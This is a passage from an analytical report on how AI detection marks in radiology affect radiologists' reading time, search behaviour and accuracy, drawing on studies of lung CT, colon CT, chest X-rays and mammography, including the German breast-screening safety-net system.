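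An unaided reading took between 135 and 235 seconds in these studies, so a saving of 499 seconds is impossible. The interval is so wide that it gives almost no information. The calculation has other problems too. All the studies date from 2010 to 2022, and some tested software that predates neural networks. Singh and colleagues left out a study with much longer readings, estimated the spread of times in another from its shortest and longest readings, and added reading time to their analysis after registering the protocol. They also tested how much the result for marks visible from the start depended on each of the two studies, and dropping either one gave a difference of exactly zero. At least one of these zeros must be wrong, because dropping one study should leave the other's own result.

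Singh and colleagues' estimate for detection is stronger. In three studies, radiologists found 14 percentage points more of the nodules with AI than without it (interval 11 to 18). They acknowledge that the true interval is wider, because the same radiologists read the same scans with and without AI and the published data didn't let them account for this. The meta-analysis supports a gain in detection but doesn't establish how reading time changes when AI is used before, during or after the radiologist's search.

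### Where marks did save time

Other studies have found that AI shortened reading time. AuntMinnie's *AI improves radiologists' performance for identifying lung cancer on CT* describes a reader study with 340 scans, 133 of which showed lung cancer. With AI, mean reading time fell from 133 to 116 seconds and sensitivity rose from 59% to 73%.

The saving was larger for brain aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 MR scans of the brain's blood vessels with and without AI. With AI, they looked at the marks first and then at the original images. Mean reading time fell from 179.4 seconds to 136.0, and readers at every level of experience were faster. Sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, but all of the gain came from the three least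 experienced readers, who also raised more false alarms.

The study's choice of scans favored the AI. Every scan had at least one mark, and half had a false one. Outside the study, about 2% of people have an aneurysm, and about 82% of scans would have no marks at the accuracy Kim and colleagues assume for such software. The study has no reading times for unmarked scans, and it didn't test what happens when the AI misses an aneurysm. In earlier studies of various aneurysm detectors, sensitivity ranged from 67% to 100%. Many of the readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and worried little about what it might leave out. Some said that having the AI's results made them complacent. If radiologists relied entirely on marks from an AI with 67% sensitivity, they would miss at least a third of the aneurysms, compared with the 12% that the nine readers in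 this study missed without AI.

*The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2023) was a much larger study, in which 11 radiologists at a Korean hospital read 18,680 chest X-rays over four months. The AI's results were visible for two months and hidden for the other two. Mean reading time was 13.3 seconds with AI and 14.8 without.

| | AI hidden | AI visible |
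|---|---|---|
| AI found nothing abnormal | 13.1 s | 10.8 s |
| AI found an abnormality | 18.4 s | 18.6 s |

All the time saved came from X-rays on which the AI had found nothing. In the months with AI, fewer of the X-rays contained abnormalities (37% against 45%), perhaps because radiologists could see the AI's scores in their worklists and pick easy ones. That would affect the overall averages more than the two rows of the table, but radiologists may have picked the easiest X-rays within each row too. Shin and colleagues also left out every reading longer than 51 seconds, about 12% of the total, so any X-rays on which the AI caused a long delay are missing. An earlier study of the same company's software in people having health checks found the opposite pattern, with radiologists taking longer over normal X-rays and less time over abnormal ones when they used it.

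When the AI marks nothing on an image, the radiologist can save time only by searching less, deciding sooner or writing the report faster. Shin and colleagues think the AI's clean result gave radiologists the confidence to decide faster. They measured the time from opening the X-ray to transcribing the report, so they can't distinguish faster decisions from a shorter search. Eye tracking can, and researchers have used it on mammograms.

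Patients with a missed abnormality are at risk either way. If the AI overlooks a nodule, the X-ray falls into the group that radiologists now read about two seconds faster. The time is saved on the work that determines u, the share of the AI's misses that the reader detects. Shin and colleagues measured only time, so we can't tell from their study whether u fell.

### Checking only the prompts on colon scans

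Reading only the regions the AI flags should save the most time, and radiologists have come closest to testing it on CT scans of the colon. In CT colonography, a technician inflates the patient's colon with gas and scans it twice, first with the patient lying face up and then face down. The radiologist looks for polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer, and for masses, which are larger and more likely to be cancer already.

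Iussich, Correale and colleagues (2013), in *CT colonography*, had three experienced radiologists read 155 exams twice, six weeks apart. In one reading they worked without the software. In the other, they first checked every place the software had marked and then scrolled quickly through the rest of the colon. Iussich and colleagues added the quick scroll because the software was designed to find polyps and might miss masses. They expected it to take little time, since experienced radiologists spot masses easily.

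Average reading time was about the same with the software (239 seconds) as without it (243 seconds). The 239 seconds consisted of 186 for checking the marks and 53 for the quick look. Radiologists using the software identified 77% of the patients who had a polyp or mass of at least 6 mm, compared with 74% unaided, and specificity was 90% with the software and 93% without it. Both of these differences could be due to chance.

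The software had already marked all the lesions of 6 mm or more that the radiologists found this way, so the quick look took another 53 seconds without adding any. If the radiologists had stopped after checking the marks, they would have found the same lesions in 186 seconds, 23% faster than unaided reading and with similar sensitivity. This is close to a direct test of reading only the flagged regions, though radiologists might have checked the marks more carefully if they had known that no quick look would follow.

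Dropping the quick look on this evidence alone would be risky. The software marked all ten masses, the lesions most likely to be cancer, but with so few cases its true miss rate could still be as high as about 30%.

The software had marked most of the findings that were missed. It marked 71 of the 79 polyps, so s was 0.90, and including the masses raises it slightly. If its sensitivity per patient was about the same, f was around 0.85. Picking out the real marks is hard when there are about 19 false ones per patient. Flat polyps were the hardest for both the software and the radiologists. The software marked seven of the ten, and at least two of the three radiologists missed eight of the ten.

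The false marks also explain why the saving was small. Reading took about five seconds longer for each additional mark. For patients with 20 marks or fewer, the whole procedure took 187 seconds, compared with 220 unaided, a 15% saving. For patients with more marks, it was no faster than unaided reading. These radiologists were also already quick. The review *Single CT Appointment for Double Lung and Colorectal Cancer Screening* gives 30 minutes as the average for an experienced radiologist, and someone that slow might save much more.

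*Computer-Aided Detection for Computed Tomographic Colonography Screening* (Iussich, Correale and colleagues, 2014) compared this order with second-look reading. The study recruited 182 people with a positive stool test, who had a colonoscopy on the same day as the scan. Ninety-three of them had a cancer or an adenoma (a polyp that can become cancer) of at least 6 mm.

| Reading order | Patients detected | Mean seconds |
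|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 79.6% | 319 |
| Second-look | 86.0% | 496 |
| Marks first, then a quick look | 89.2% | 378 |

Radiologists detected more patients with the software than without it in both reading orders, and the difference between the two orders could be chance. Reading the marks first took two minutes less than second-look reading. Different radiologists read the same patients for the first and last rows of the table, so part of the gain in sensitivity could be due to differences between the radiologists. The software's maker helped pay for the study and employed two of its authors.

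Even when radiologists search the whole colon, it matters when they see the AI's marks. In a London study by Halligan and colleagues, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *Second-reader CAD improves VC sensitivity*, software improved detection more when radiologists saw its marks after their own search than when the marks were visible throughout. Regge, Della Monica and colleagues (2013), in *Efficacy of computer-aided detection as a second reader for 6-9-mm lesions*, found that a second look with detection software helped experienced readers detect more polyps of 6 to 9 mm and added 1.6 minutes per patient.

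Modern lung nodule detectors make far fewer false marks than this colon software did. *Strategies for sustainable lung cancer screening* cites one figure of 0.44 false marks per scan at 93.2% sensitivity, and reading-time savings of up to 62% with such software. Dismissing so few false marks takes almost no time. Radiologists still have to assess the real but harmless nodules, which Lee and colleagues' study suggests are on most scans.

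### Scans that no radiologist opens

In British lung-screening research, "AI as first reader" instead means what this report calls pre-screening, where the AI reads all the scans and the radiologist opens only those with a nodule above a certain size. Lancaster, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Histological proven AI performance in the UKLS CT lung cancer screening study*, tested this on 1,252 scans from the UK Lung Cancer Screening trial, using a threshold of 100 mm³, the volume of a ball just under 6 mm across.

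The researchers estimate that this could cut reading work by up to 79%, far more than the 15% of exams that Lee and colleagues' AI cleared. Part of the gap comes from the size threshold, and part seems to come from the choice of comparison. *Negligible impact of perifissural nodules in an AI-first reader workflow* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI in the same trial found a nodule of at least 100 mm³ in 431 participants (34%). If a radiologist read only those scans, once each, 66% of the scans would go unread.

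The larger figure makes sense if the alternative is double reading, in which two radiologists read every scan, as experts have advised for lung screening. An earlier study by the same group supports this explanation. Hospital Healthcare's *Standalone AI reader could significantly reduce radiologist workload in lung cancer screening* reports that the AI would have sent 128 of the study's 283 scans to a radiologist. That is 77% fewer readings than the 566 needed for double reading, which matches the lower end of the published range of 77% to 87%. A department with one reader per scan would save 55% of its readings.

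The AI in the UK trial marked all 31 lung cancers that screening detected in the first round, but it classed one of those scans as negative because the cancer was smaller than 100 mm³. In a clinic where radiologists skipped the scans that the AI classed as negative, nobody would have opened that one, although Lancaster and colleagues conclude that using AI this way does not lead to missed cancers. A radiologist who saw the nodule might have noticed something suspicious about its shape, but would also have cleared the patient if they had applied the same size limit strictly.

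They also report that 99.8% of the people whose scans the AI cleared had no cancer, but 97.5% of all participants had no cancer either. A more informative figure is the share of cancers on scans that a radiologist would have opened, which was 30 of 31, or 97%. With so few cancers, the true miss rate could be as high as 17%.

The AI did less well when judged against an expert panel that assessed every scan for nodules needing follow-up. Of the scans the AI cleared, 8% had such a nodule. If it cleared about 820 scans, as Jiang and colleagues' count implies, it missed about 66 scans with such a nodule, or about 15% of all scans that had one. Most of these nodules will never become cancer, so whether the misses matter depends on how many do.

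*The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)*, a study of women at high risk, found a similar rate. Among 990 scans, software from Siemens Healthineers missed or under-graded 29 that needed follow-up, a sensitivity of 86%. None of the cancers treated by the end of the study were among the 29. The researchers reclassified the 29 using newer European criteria, and all were negative. That is reassuring for those women, but the newer criteria would presumably also have reclassified some of the scans that the AI got right, so its sensitivity might not be any higher under them.

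The reported potential workload saving of 49% counts only the 489 scans that the AI correctly cleared. A department can't tell in advance which clearances are correct, so it would also leave unread the 23 scans on which the AI missed the nodule entirely, bringing the total saving to about 52%.

A size threshold also creates some unnecessary work. The AI can't recognise perifissural nodules, which are harmless spots beside the folds that divide the lung into lobes, so it sends those above the threshold to a radiologist. Jiang and colleagues found that these nodules were the only reason for review in 24 of the 1,252 participants. None of the 57 typical perifissural nodules was cancer.

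In all of these studies, people also read the scans, so the results show what a radiologist would have skipped, but no one actually skipped anything. A radiologist who relied on a nodule detector and never opened a chest scan would also miss other problems, such as enlarged lymph nodes, because the detector doesn't look for them.

### What the licences allow

In most approved uses of AI for CT, the radiologist still searches the whole scan. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023), a statement from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, reports that manufacturers had validated most commercial software for full reading with marks or for second-look reading. It adds that no product was then licensed for clinical use as a first reader, where the radiologist checks only the AI's results. The statement predates the British and Swedish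 results, but *Pulmonary nodules*, a review from October 2026, still describes AI nodule detection as an aid to the radiologist and not a replacement.

Two decades earlier, US regulators approved the ThinPrep imager for cervical screening with a complete procedure for reading only the flagged regions, including the rule for when to search the whole slide. CT software, by contrast, usually adds marks to the ordinary viewing screen and is licensed on the assumption that the radiologist will search the rest of the scan.

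Gleeson and colleagues worry that junior radiologists on night duty will base their reports on the AI's results alone, which the licence does not cover. They also expect trainees to get less practice reading scans unaided, and so be less able to challenge the AI when it is wrong. A hospital would find it hard to tell from its records which reports relied on the AI alone, because a full reading and a quick check of the AI's marks can produce the same report.

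## Mammograms: how AI marks change where radiologists look

The licences for CT software are based on the assumption that radiologists who see the AI's marks still search the rest of the image. Researchers have tested this with eye trackers, mainly on mammograms. A screening exam normally consists of four images, two of each breast.

### Less time on the breast, more on the cancer

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eye movements of 12 breast-screening radiologists with 4 to 32 years of experience. Each read 150 exams, half with cancer, once unaided and once with a commercial AI system. The system put each exam in a risk category, and the radiologists could switch on marks that showed suspicious regions, each with a score from 1 to 100.

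| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% |
| Seconds per exam | 29.4 | 30.8 |
| Share of the breast looked at | 11.1% | 9.5% |
| Seconds spent looking at the cancer | 4.4 | 5.4 |

The area under the curve is the probability that a radiologist rates an exam with cancer as more suspicious than one without. Both this probability and the time spent looking at the cancer rose by more than chance would explain. The differences in sensitivity, specificity and reading time could be due to chance.

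With AI, the share of the breast that radiologists looked at fell by about a seventh, counting everything within 2.5 degrees of the points where their eyes came to rest, a circle about three fingers wide at arm's length. Even without AI, they looked directly at only a ninth of the breast. Experienced readers get a quick impression of the whole image and then look closely at the places that stand out, so even in a full search they don't look directly at every part. With AI, they looked closely at fewer places. They covered more of the breast before switching the marks on than afterwards.

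Average reading time barely changed, but the average combined two opposite effects. According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), a low AI score seemed to reassure the radiologists and speed them up, while a high score made them look again. Half of the test exams contained cancer, but nearly all exams in real screening are normal, so radiologists would probably save time overall. As with the chest X-rays in Korea, they would save it on exams that the AI rates as clear, including any with cancer that it missed.

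The study provides little evidence on how many cancers radiologists miss because of the narrower search, since the AI left few cancers unmarked. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* quotes an editorial in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe noted that the AI alone outperformed the radiologists working with it. Measuring this effect would require a test set with many cancers that the AI has missed.

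### Cancers without a mark

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) assembled 60 mammography exams for *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read them without AI and again six weeks later with Lunit's AI software. The AI had marked the cancer in 26 exams and missed it in 14. It had marked normal tissue in 14 exams of healthy women and correctly left the other six unmarked.

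The median reader detected ten of the 14 cancers that the software had missed (71%) when reading without AI, but only five or six (39%) when reading with it.

The readers' eye movements changed far less than their detection rate. On these exams their eyes paused 0.44 times a second with AI and 0.47 times without it, a drop of 6%. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers' explanation that readers searched less and paused less often when the AI hadn't highlighted the right area. That probably contributed, but a 6% drop is a weak explanation for losing nearly half of the detections. Readers may also have judged what they saw differently. A reader who is unsure about a faint shadow may call the woman back when working alone, but let it go when the AI hasn't marked it. The pause rate can't separate the two explanations, because it counts pauses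 anywhere on the image.

The readers always used the AI in the second round, so anything else that changed between the rounds would look like an effect of the AI. They also had little experience using AI. With more practice, they might learn where the software fails or come to trust it more.

In an older experiment, Alberdi and colleagues found a loss of about the same size. Film readers were less than half as likely to call back an unmarked cancer with computer support as without it. The researchers didn't assign readers to the two groups at random. But they clearly instructed the readers with support to study the films in the normal way before looking at the marks, which were on a separate paper copy. Those readers' training had also included examples of inappropriate marks.

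The same readers had already used the tool in a larger trial, where it missed about a third of the cancers. In the new set it missed two-thirds, and the researchers had chosen the cases so that the change would be hard to notice. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists used to a good AI may not notice when a software update makes it worse.

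In both experiments, readers were about half as likely to detect an unmarked cancer when they had the marks. In the earlier worked example, with *u* at 0.50, searching the unflagged area added 40 findings, at about five hours each where one image in five holds a finding. Halving *u* to 0.25 reduces this to 20 findings, at about ten hours each.

Full reading with marks still detects 894 findings, compared with 850 for the unaided reader. With *u* at 0.25, it falls behind only if the detector's sensitivity is below 0.86. This threshold is rough, because a detector that misses more cancers also misses easier ones, which readers are more likely to find themselves. In Alberdi and colleagues' set, the detector's sensitivity was only 0.33, and the readers who used it did worse overall than those who didn't.

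### Marks on normal tissue

Taib and colleagues' readers handled false flags better. On the 14 healthy exams that the AI had marked, specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. These exams were easy to misread, and the median reader working alone wrongly called back 11 of the 14 women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one exam on which the AI had drawn three marks. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI.

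Readers' pauses on these exams were slightly shorter with AI (0.54 seconds against 0.56), which the researchers interpret as a quicker, more superficial check of the marks. Low scores may also have helped, because readers may have taken them as a sign that the tissue was probably normal. The three marks in the example scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Readers may also have become less willing to call anyone back in the second round, which would explain part of the loss on unmarked cancers too.

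False AI marks are more likely to mislead less experienced readers. In the aneurysm study described earlier, Kim and colleagues examined scans on which the AI had marked something that wasn't an aneurysm. The least experienced readers gave these scans the lowest suspicion rating in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

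Taib and colleagues suggest that manufacturers should tune their software to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. They add that manufacturers should do this without increasing the number of marks, because reading took 25 seconds for exams with no marks and 34 seconds for exams with four or more. Lowering the software's threshold would add marks, so meeting both goals would require a better detector.

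### Chest X-rays, where marks led to a longer search

Marks had the opposite effect on gaze in a small study of chest X-rays. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists read 180 X-rays with and without boxes around suspicious spots. The researchers placed the boxes themselves instead of using a real AI, putting them on 80% of the lung lesions and 20% of the normal X-rays.

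With the boxes, the radiologists took 4.9 seconds longer per X-ray and looked at 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. They reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and spent 1.3 seconds longer on it.

Several differences in design could explain the contrast with mammograms:

- The gaze analysis covers only the 96 X-rays on which a box correctly marked the lesion. These are the images on which a mark gives the reader something to check, and they exclude every image on which the reader might have relaxed because nothing was marked.
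- The researchers had told the radiologists that the AI's sensitivity was 80%, which gave them a good reason to keep searching.
- All three radiologists read with the boxes first. By the second session, at least two weeks later, they knew the task and may have remembered some of the images, so they would probably have been faster anyway.

The 2025 preprint by Matsumoto and colleagues gives some evidence that the order of the sessions affected reading time. On X-rays with a lesion but no box, the screen looked the same in both sessions, but one radiologist's median time was 21.4 seconds in the session with boxes and 13.4 in the session without, and another's was 11.7 and 5.0. (These figures assume that the appendix's column headings are swapped, as a comparison with the main results suggests.) These X-rays had no boxes to check, so the radiologists were slower either because the session with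 boxes was their first or because they knew that the AI missed some lesions and read more carefully. The comparison includes only ten X-rays for one radiologist and eight for the other.

The three radiologists also relied on the boxes to different degrees. Twelve X-rays had a lesion but no box. The quickest radiologist detected eight of these lesions in the session without boxes and two in the session with them. This radiologist's answers matched the boxes on 95% of all the X-rays. The other two did slightly better on the unmarked lesions in the session with boxes, detecting eight instead of seven and seven instead of five. Together, the three detected the lesion in 17 of 36 readings with the boxes and 20 of 36 without. The drop came entirely from the quickest radiologist, who had largely stopped searching.

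### Experiments with students

Studies of how people behave when cancers are rare need each reader to look at hundreds or thousands of images, and few radiologists have time for that. Melina Kunar, a psychologist at the University of Warwick, and colleagues have worked with students instead. They take real mammograms of healthy breasts, paste a cancer into some of them and train the students to recognise it.

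*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) reports five experiments on how well people detect cancers when cancers are rare and a computer aid marks some of them. Participants missed fewer cancers when the aid marked the right place. When it marked the wrong place or nothing, they missed more than people who had no aid, which the researchers called over-reliance. Participants were also more likely to misidentify a mass that lay outside the mark, so the aid affected how they judged masses as well as where they searched.

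In Kunar's *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), twenty students each looked at 1,000 images, 100 of which had a cancer. The aid correctly marked 60 of the cancers, marked the wrong place on 20 of the cancer images and left the other 20 unmarked. When the marks were visible from the start, the students missed 6% of the correctly marked cancers but 29% of cancers overall. This implies that they missed between 40% and 64% of the other cancers, depending on how the 29% average weights the three groups. They missed the most when there was no mark.

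Warnings can help if they are strong enough. In Kunar and Watson (2023), *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling participants beforehand about the aid's drawbacks made no difference. A stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced over-reliance, and did so again in a third experiment with rarer cancers. Some over-reliance remained, though, and marks attracted participants' attention even when they had been told to ignore them.

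The students' task was very different from a radiologist's. They saw one image at a time, with no earlier mammograms for comparison, and nobody's health depended on their answers. In one experiment they took just over a second to make their first decision, while the radiologists in Gommers and colleagues' study took about half a minute. One image in ten had a cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in screening.

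Some of the laboratory results carry over to radiologists. People miss about 30% of targets in laboratory searches when 1% of images contain one, and Evans and colleagues found the same miss rate among radiologists in a working clinic. Professionals also did worse on unmarked cancers in the studies by Taib and colleagues and by Alberdi and colleagues. The results for false flags carry over less well. Students raised more false alarms when the aid marked normal tissue, as did Kim and colleagues' inexperienced readers, but experienced readers mostly did not. The experiments are most useful for comparing ways of displaying the marks, because researchers have tried more of these on students than on radiologists.

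### Showing the marks after an unaided search

The US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to read a mammogram alone before they turn on detection software of this kind. Kunar compared this order with showing the marks from the start. When the students answered before seeing the marks and then confirmed or changed their answer, they missed 21% of the cancers, compared with 29% when the marks were visible from the start. They did not raise more false alarms.

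The gain came from images on which the aid had marked the wrong place. On images with no marks, the difference between the two orders could be chance. Searching first without marks therefore seems to protect people from being distracted by a wrong mark, but there is less evidence that it helps them find cancers on unmarked images. The students also missed slightly more of the correctly marked cancers when they searched first (11%, against 6% with marks from the start), perhaps because they were reluctant to change an answer they had already given.

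People may also search less thoroughly at first when they know that marks will follow. Kunar describes an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which observers looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than when no marks were coming. Kunar argues that the lower miss rate in the new experiment is evidence against this effect, but that experiment compared two ways of displaying marks, while Du-Crow and colleagues compared marks with no marks. Alberdi and colleagues' readers, who were told to look at the films first, still did worse on unmarked cancers than readers without the tool.

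In Kunar's experiment, the second look added half a second to a first search of 1.25 seconds, or about 40%. On real mammograms, Tchou and colleagues found that checking the marks added 19% to the reading time, according to the review *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. In one of the colon CT studies described earlier, it added more than half. A German system, covered in the next section, uses the same order for whole exams and interrupts the reader only when they call an exam normal and the AI flags it.

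### Letting the reader ask for the marks

Kunar also let students choose, after a first answer, whether to see the marks. The students asked for them on only 34% of the images. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when they saw the marks from the start, but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%).

The students asked for the marks about as often when there was a cancer (40%) as when there wasn't (35%), so they couldn't tell which images they needed help with. Help on request has this basic weakness because someone who has overlooked a cancer has no particular reason to ask. Many of the students were also careless, and Kunar discarded 14% of the data, nearly all of it because they had answered in under a fifth of a second. Radiologists would presumably take more care.

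### Clicking on a suspicious spot

Nico Karssemeijer's group in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, designed a display that shows even less. The software analyses the whole mammogram but shows nothing until the reader clicks on a spot. If it rated that spot suspicious, it displays an outline and a score. The researchers believed that radiologists often see a mass and misjudge it, so the display helps readers judge the spots they find themselves. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* explains that radiologists clicked on only a few places, so few false marks appeared.

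*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) compared this display with ordinary marks. Nine screening radiologists and three trainees read 200 exams, 80 of them with cancer. The accuracy score required readers to point to the right place and covered only the low false-positive rates usual in screening. It was 0.57 without the software, unchanged with ordinary marks, and 0.62 with the click-based display.

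In an earlier test of the same idea, Samulski, Hupse and colleagues' *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010), four screening radiologists and five non-radiologists read 120 exams. Sensitivity rose from 25.1% to 34.8%, while average reading time rose only from 84.7 to 85.9 seconds. In Samulski, Snoeren and colleagues' *Computer-aided detection as a decision assistant* (2011), six non-radiologists read 223 chest X-rays, and clicking was again better than ordinary marks at low false-positive rates.

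Kunar's results for marks on request look less favourable, but the displays differed. Kunar's students saw all the marks once they asked, while the Dutch readers saw only what the software had found at the spot they were already worried about. Two in five of the Dutch exams contained a cancer, so readers had good reason to click. Kunar also notes that readers saw some mammograms more than once, which tends to improve performance.

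Unlike flagged-only reading, clicking can't help with a cancer that the reader never notices. It would do little for tissue slides like those in Ohio, where most of the missed tumours were in places the pathologists never looked at. Clicking may also lead the reader to dismiss a cancer they suspect, because nothing comes up if the software has missed it. The display saves no time, since the reader still has to search the whole image.

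### A message without a location

A mark on the image attracts the eye and covers some tissue. A message beside the mammogram can avoid both problems. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested such messages with 152 students in four groups. Each student viewed 300 images, 30 of which showed a cancer, and the message was right two-thirds of the time. Two groups saw a message only with suspicious images. It read "Cancer Present" for one group and "Cancer Likely" for the other. The other two groups saw a message with every image, which could also read "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely".

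Participants still relied too much on the aid when it put no marks on the image. Over-reliance was greatest in the groups that saw a message on every image, so an explicit all-clear seems to do more harm than showing no message on that image. The group that saw a message only on suspicious images ("Cancer Present") missed the fewest cancers. No group worked without the aid, so the experiment can't show whether any of these messages was better than having no aid.

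Radiologists follow such messages too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram had a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

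| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists did not read any mammograms without suggestions, so harder mammograms may explain some of the gap. A recent study from Milan found a smaller effect. Radiologists there followed deliberately wrong AI recommendations in about a third of cases, according to Tschabuschnig in *Women's Imaging Insider*.

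When AI labels an exam suspicious without showing where, the reader still has to search all of it. Such labels can therefore save time only on exams marked clear. The system in Gommers and colleagues' study gave every exam a risk category, including "low", so it resembles the format that produced the most over-reliance in the students. According to RSNA, the researchers are now testing whether radiologists should see the AI's results as soon as they open an exam or only when they ask. They are also developing ways to predict when the AI is uncertain, so that it can offer help selectively.

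## Breast screening: AI that sorts whole exams and alerts after a normal reading

Screening radiologists find cancer in about six of every 1,000 women, so nearly all of their reports are normal. A department can use AI to sort whole exams instead of regions, then spend less effort on the exams that are almost certainly normal and search the others in full. This saved little on CT scans in Seoul, because lung nodules are so common that the AI could clear only 15% of the scans. Current software can clear more than half of mammograms.

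### The German system

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) studies one such system in Germany's national programme, where two radiologists independently read every mammogram. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to call the woman back.

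The software, Vara MG, scores each exam with two sets of neural networks, one tuned to miss very few cancers and the other to raise few false alarms.

- About 60% of exams get a "normal" tag, which the radiologist sees in the worklist before opening the exam.
- About 1.5% get a "safety net". The radiologist first reads the exam without any marks. If they call it suspicious, nothing further happens. If they call it normal, an alert appears with the suspicious region marked, and the radiologist either changes the verdict or rejects the alert.
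- The rest get neither.

The safety net shows its marks after radiologists have searched unaided, the order that worked better for Kunar's students, and it prompts a second look at only about one exam in 117. Radiologists see the normal tag before they search, however. Students relied most heavily on an aid that gave an explicit all-clear, and Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may lower call-backs partly through automation bias.

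Between July 2021 and February 2023, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read the mammograms of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists used the AI software. The other 201,079 formed the control group. After statistical adjustment, screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Call-back rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

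Most of the extra cancers seem to have come from the safety net. In the AI group, 3,959 exams scored high enough for it. On 2,233 of these a radiologist called the exam normal and saw the alert, and on 1,077 they changed their minds. The consensus conferences called back 541 of those women, and 204 had cancer. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women screened, out of a total gain of 1.0. (Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed all 204, which assumes that the other radiologist had not flagged any of them.)

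About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. In the earlier example of rare findings, with six flags on every image, only one flag in 1,630 was correct. Because these alerts are more often right and appear on only one exam in 117, radiologists have good reason to take them seriously.

The alerts also added little reading time. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net exams and 30 seconds for exams with neither tag nor alert. If each of the 3,959 safety-net exams took 69 seconds longer because of the alert, the extra time would total 76 hours, or about 22 minutes per cancer. This excludes the time for consensus conferences and follow-up examinations.

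### Radiologists who chose their exams

Radiologists decided for each exam whether to use the AI software, so the two groups were not randomized. Some decided after seeing the tag. They used the AI software to read all the exams tagged normal, which it listed separately, and then switched to their usual program for the others. They did this because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same program, and because the AI software couldn't enlarge all four images at once for part of the study.

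As a result, 59.4% of the exams in the AI group had a normal tag, against 53.3% in the control group, where the AI scored the exams but did not display the results. The AI group therefore contained a larger share of healthy women, which would make its detection rate look too low. Eisemann and colleagues replaced their original analysis with one that weights exams by which two radiologists read them and by the AI's tag, so that exams with a similar chance of being in either group count most.

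The weighting changes the results considerably. Before weighting, the AI group had 44.5 call-backs per 1,000 women and the control group had 38.4, so the finding that AI did not increase call-backs depends on the weighting. The unweighted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a much smaller gap than the weighted one.

The adjustment is credible because the researchers chose the method by simulation and it showed almost no effect in a comparison where AI could have had none. But it only separates exams tagged normal from all others. Among those others, 3.7% in the AI group were suspicious enough for the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group. A slightly higher share of women with cancer in the AI group could therefore explain part of the remaining gain. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

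### If nobody read the normal exams

The median reading time for exams tagged normal was 16 seconds. The means were 39 seconds with the tag and 67 without it, which suggests that a few exams in each group took much longer than the rest. The study has no reading times for the control group, so it can't show whether the tag made radiologists faster. Normal mammograms may be quick to read even without the tag.

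Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the exams tagged normal, 56.7% of the total. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and call-backs 15.0% lower. Reading time would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of exams, because exams tagged normal made up 59% of exams in the AI group but only about 46% of the reading time.

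Skipping these exams would have lost the 20 cancers that radiologists found on them in the AI group. The safety net found about ten times as many, so the total would hardly change. A department could also keep the safety net and still read every exam. If both radiologists averaged 39 seconds, reading the 154,891 exams tagged normal took them about 3,400 hours, or 170 hours for each cancer they found. A programme short of radiologists might well prefer to use those hours for other work.

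Skipping the tagged exams might have lost more than 20 cancers, because radiologists had seen the tag before they read these exams. In the control group, radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 exams that the AI scored as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. The difference is barely statistically significant and the groups were not randomized, but it is consistent with the experiments in which marks roughly halved the detection of unmarked cancers. However, radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of these exams to a consensus conference, so the tag doesn't seem to have made them less willing to raise a suspicion. At the control group's rate, skipping the tagged exams would have lost about 36 cancers, or around 2% of all those detected.

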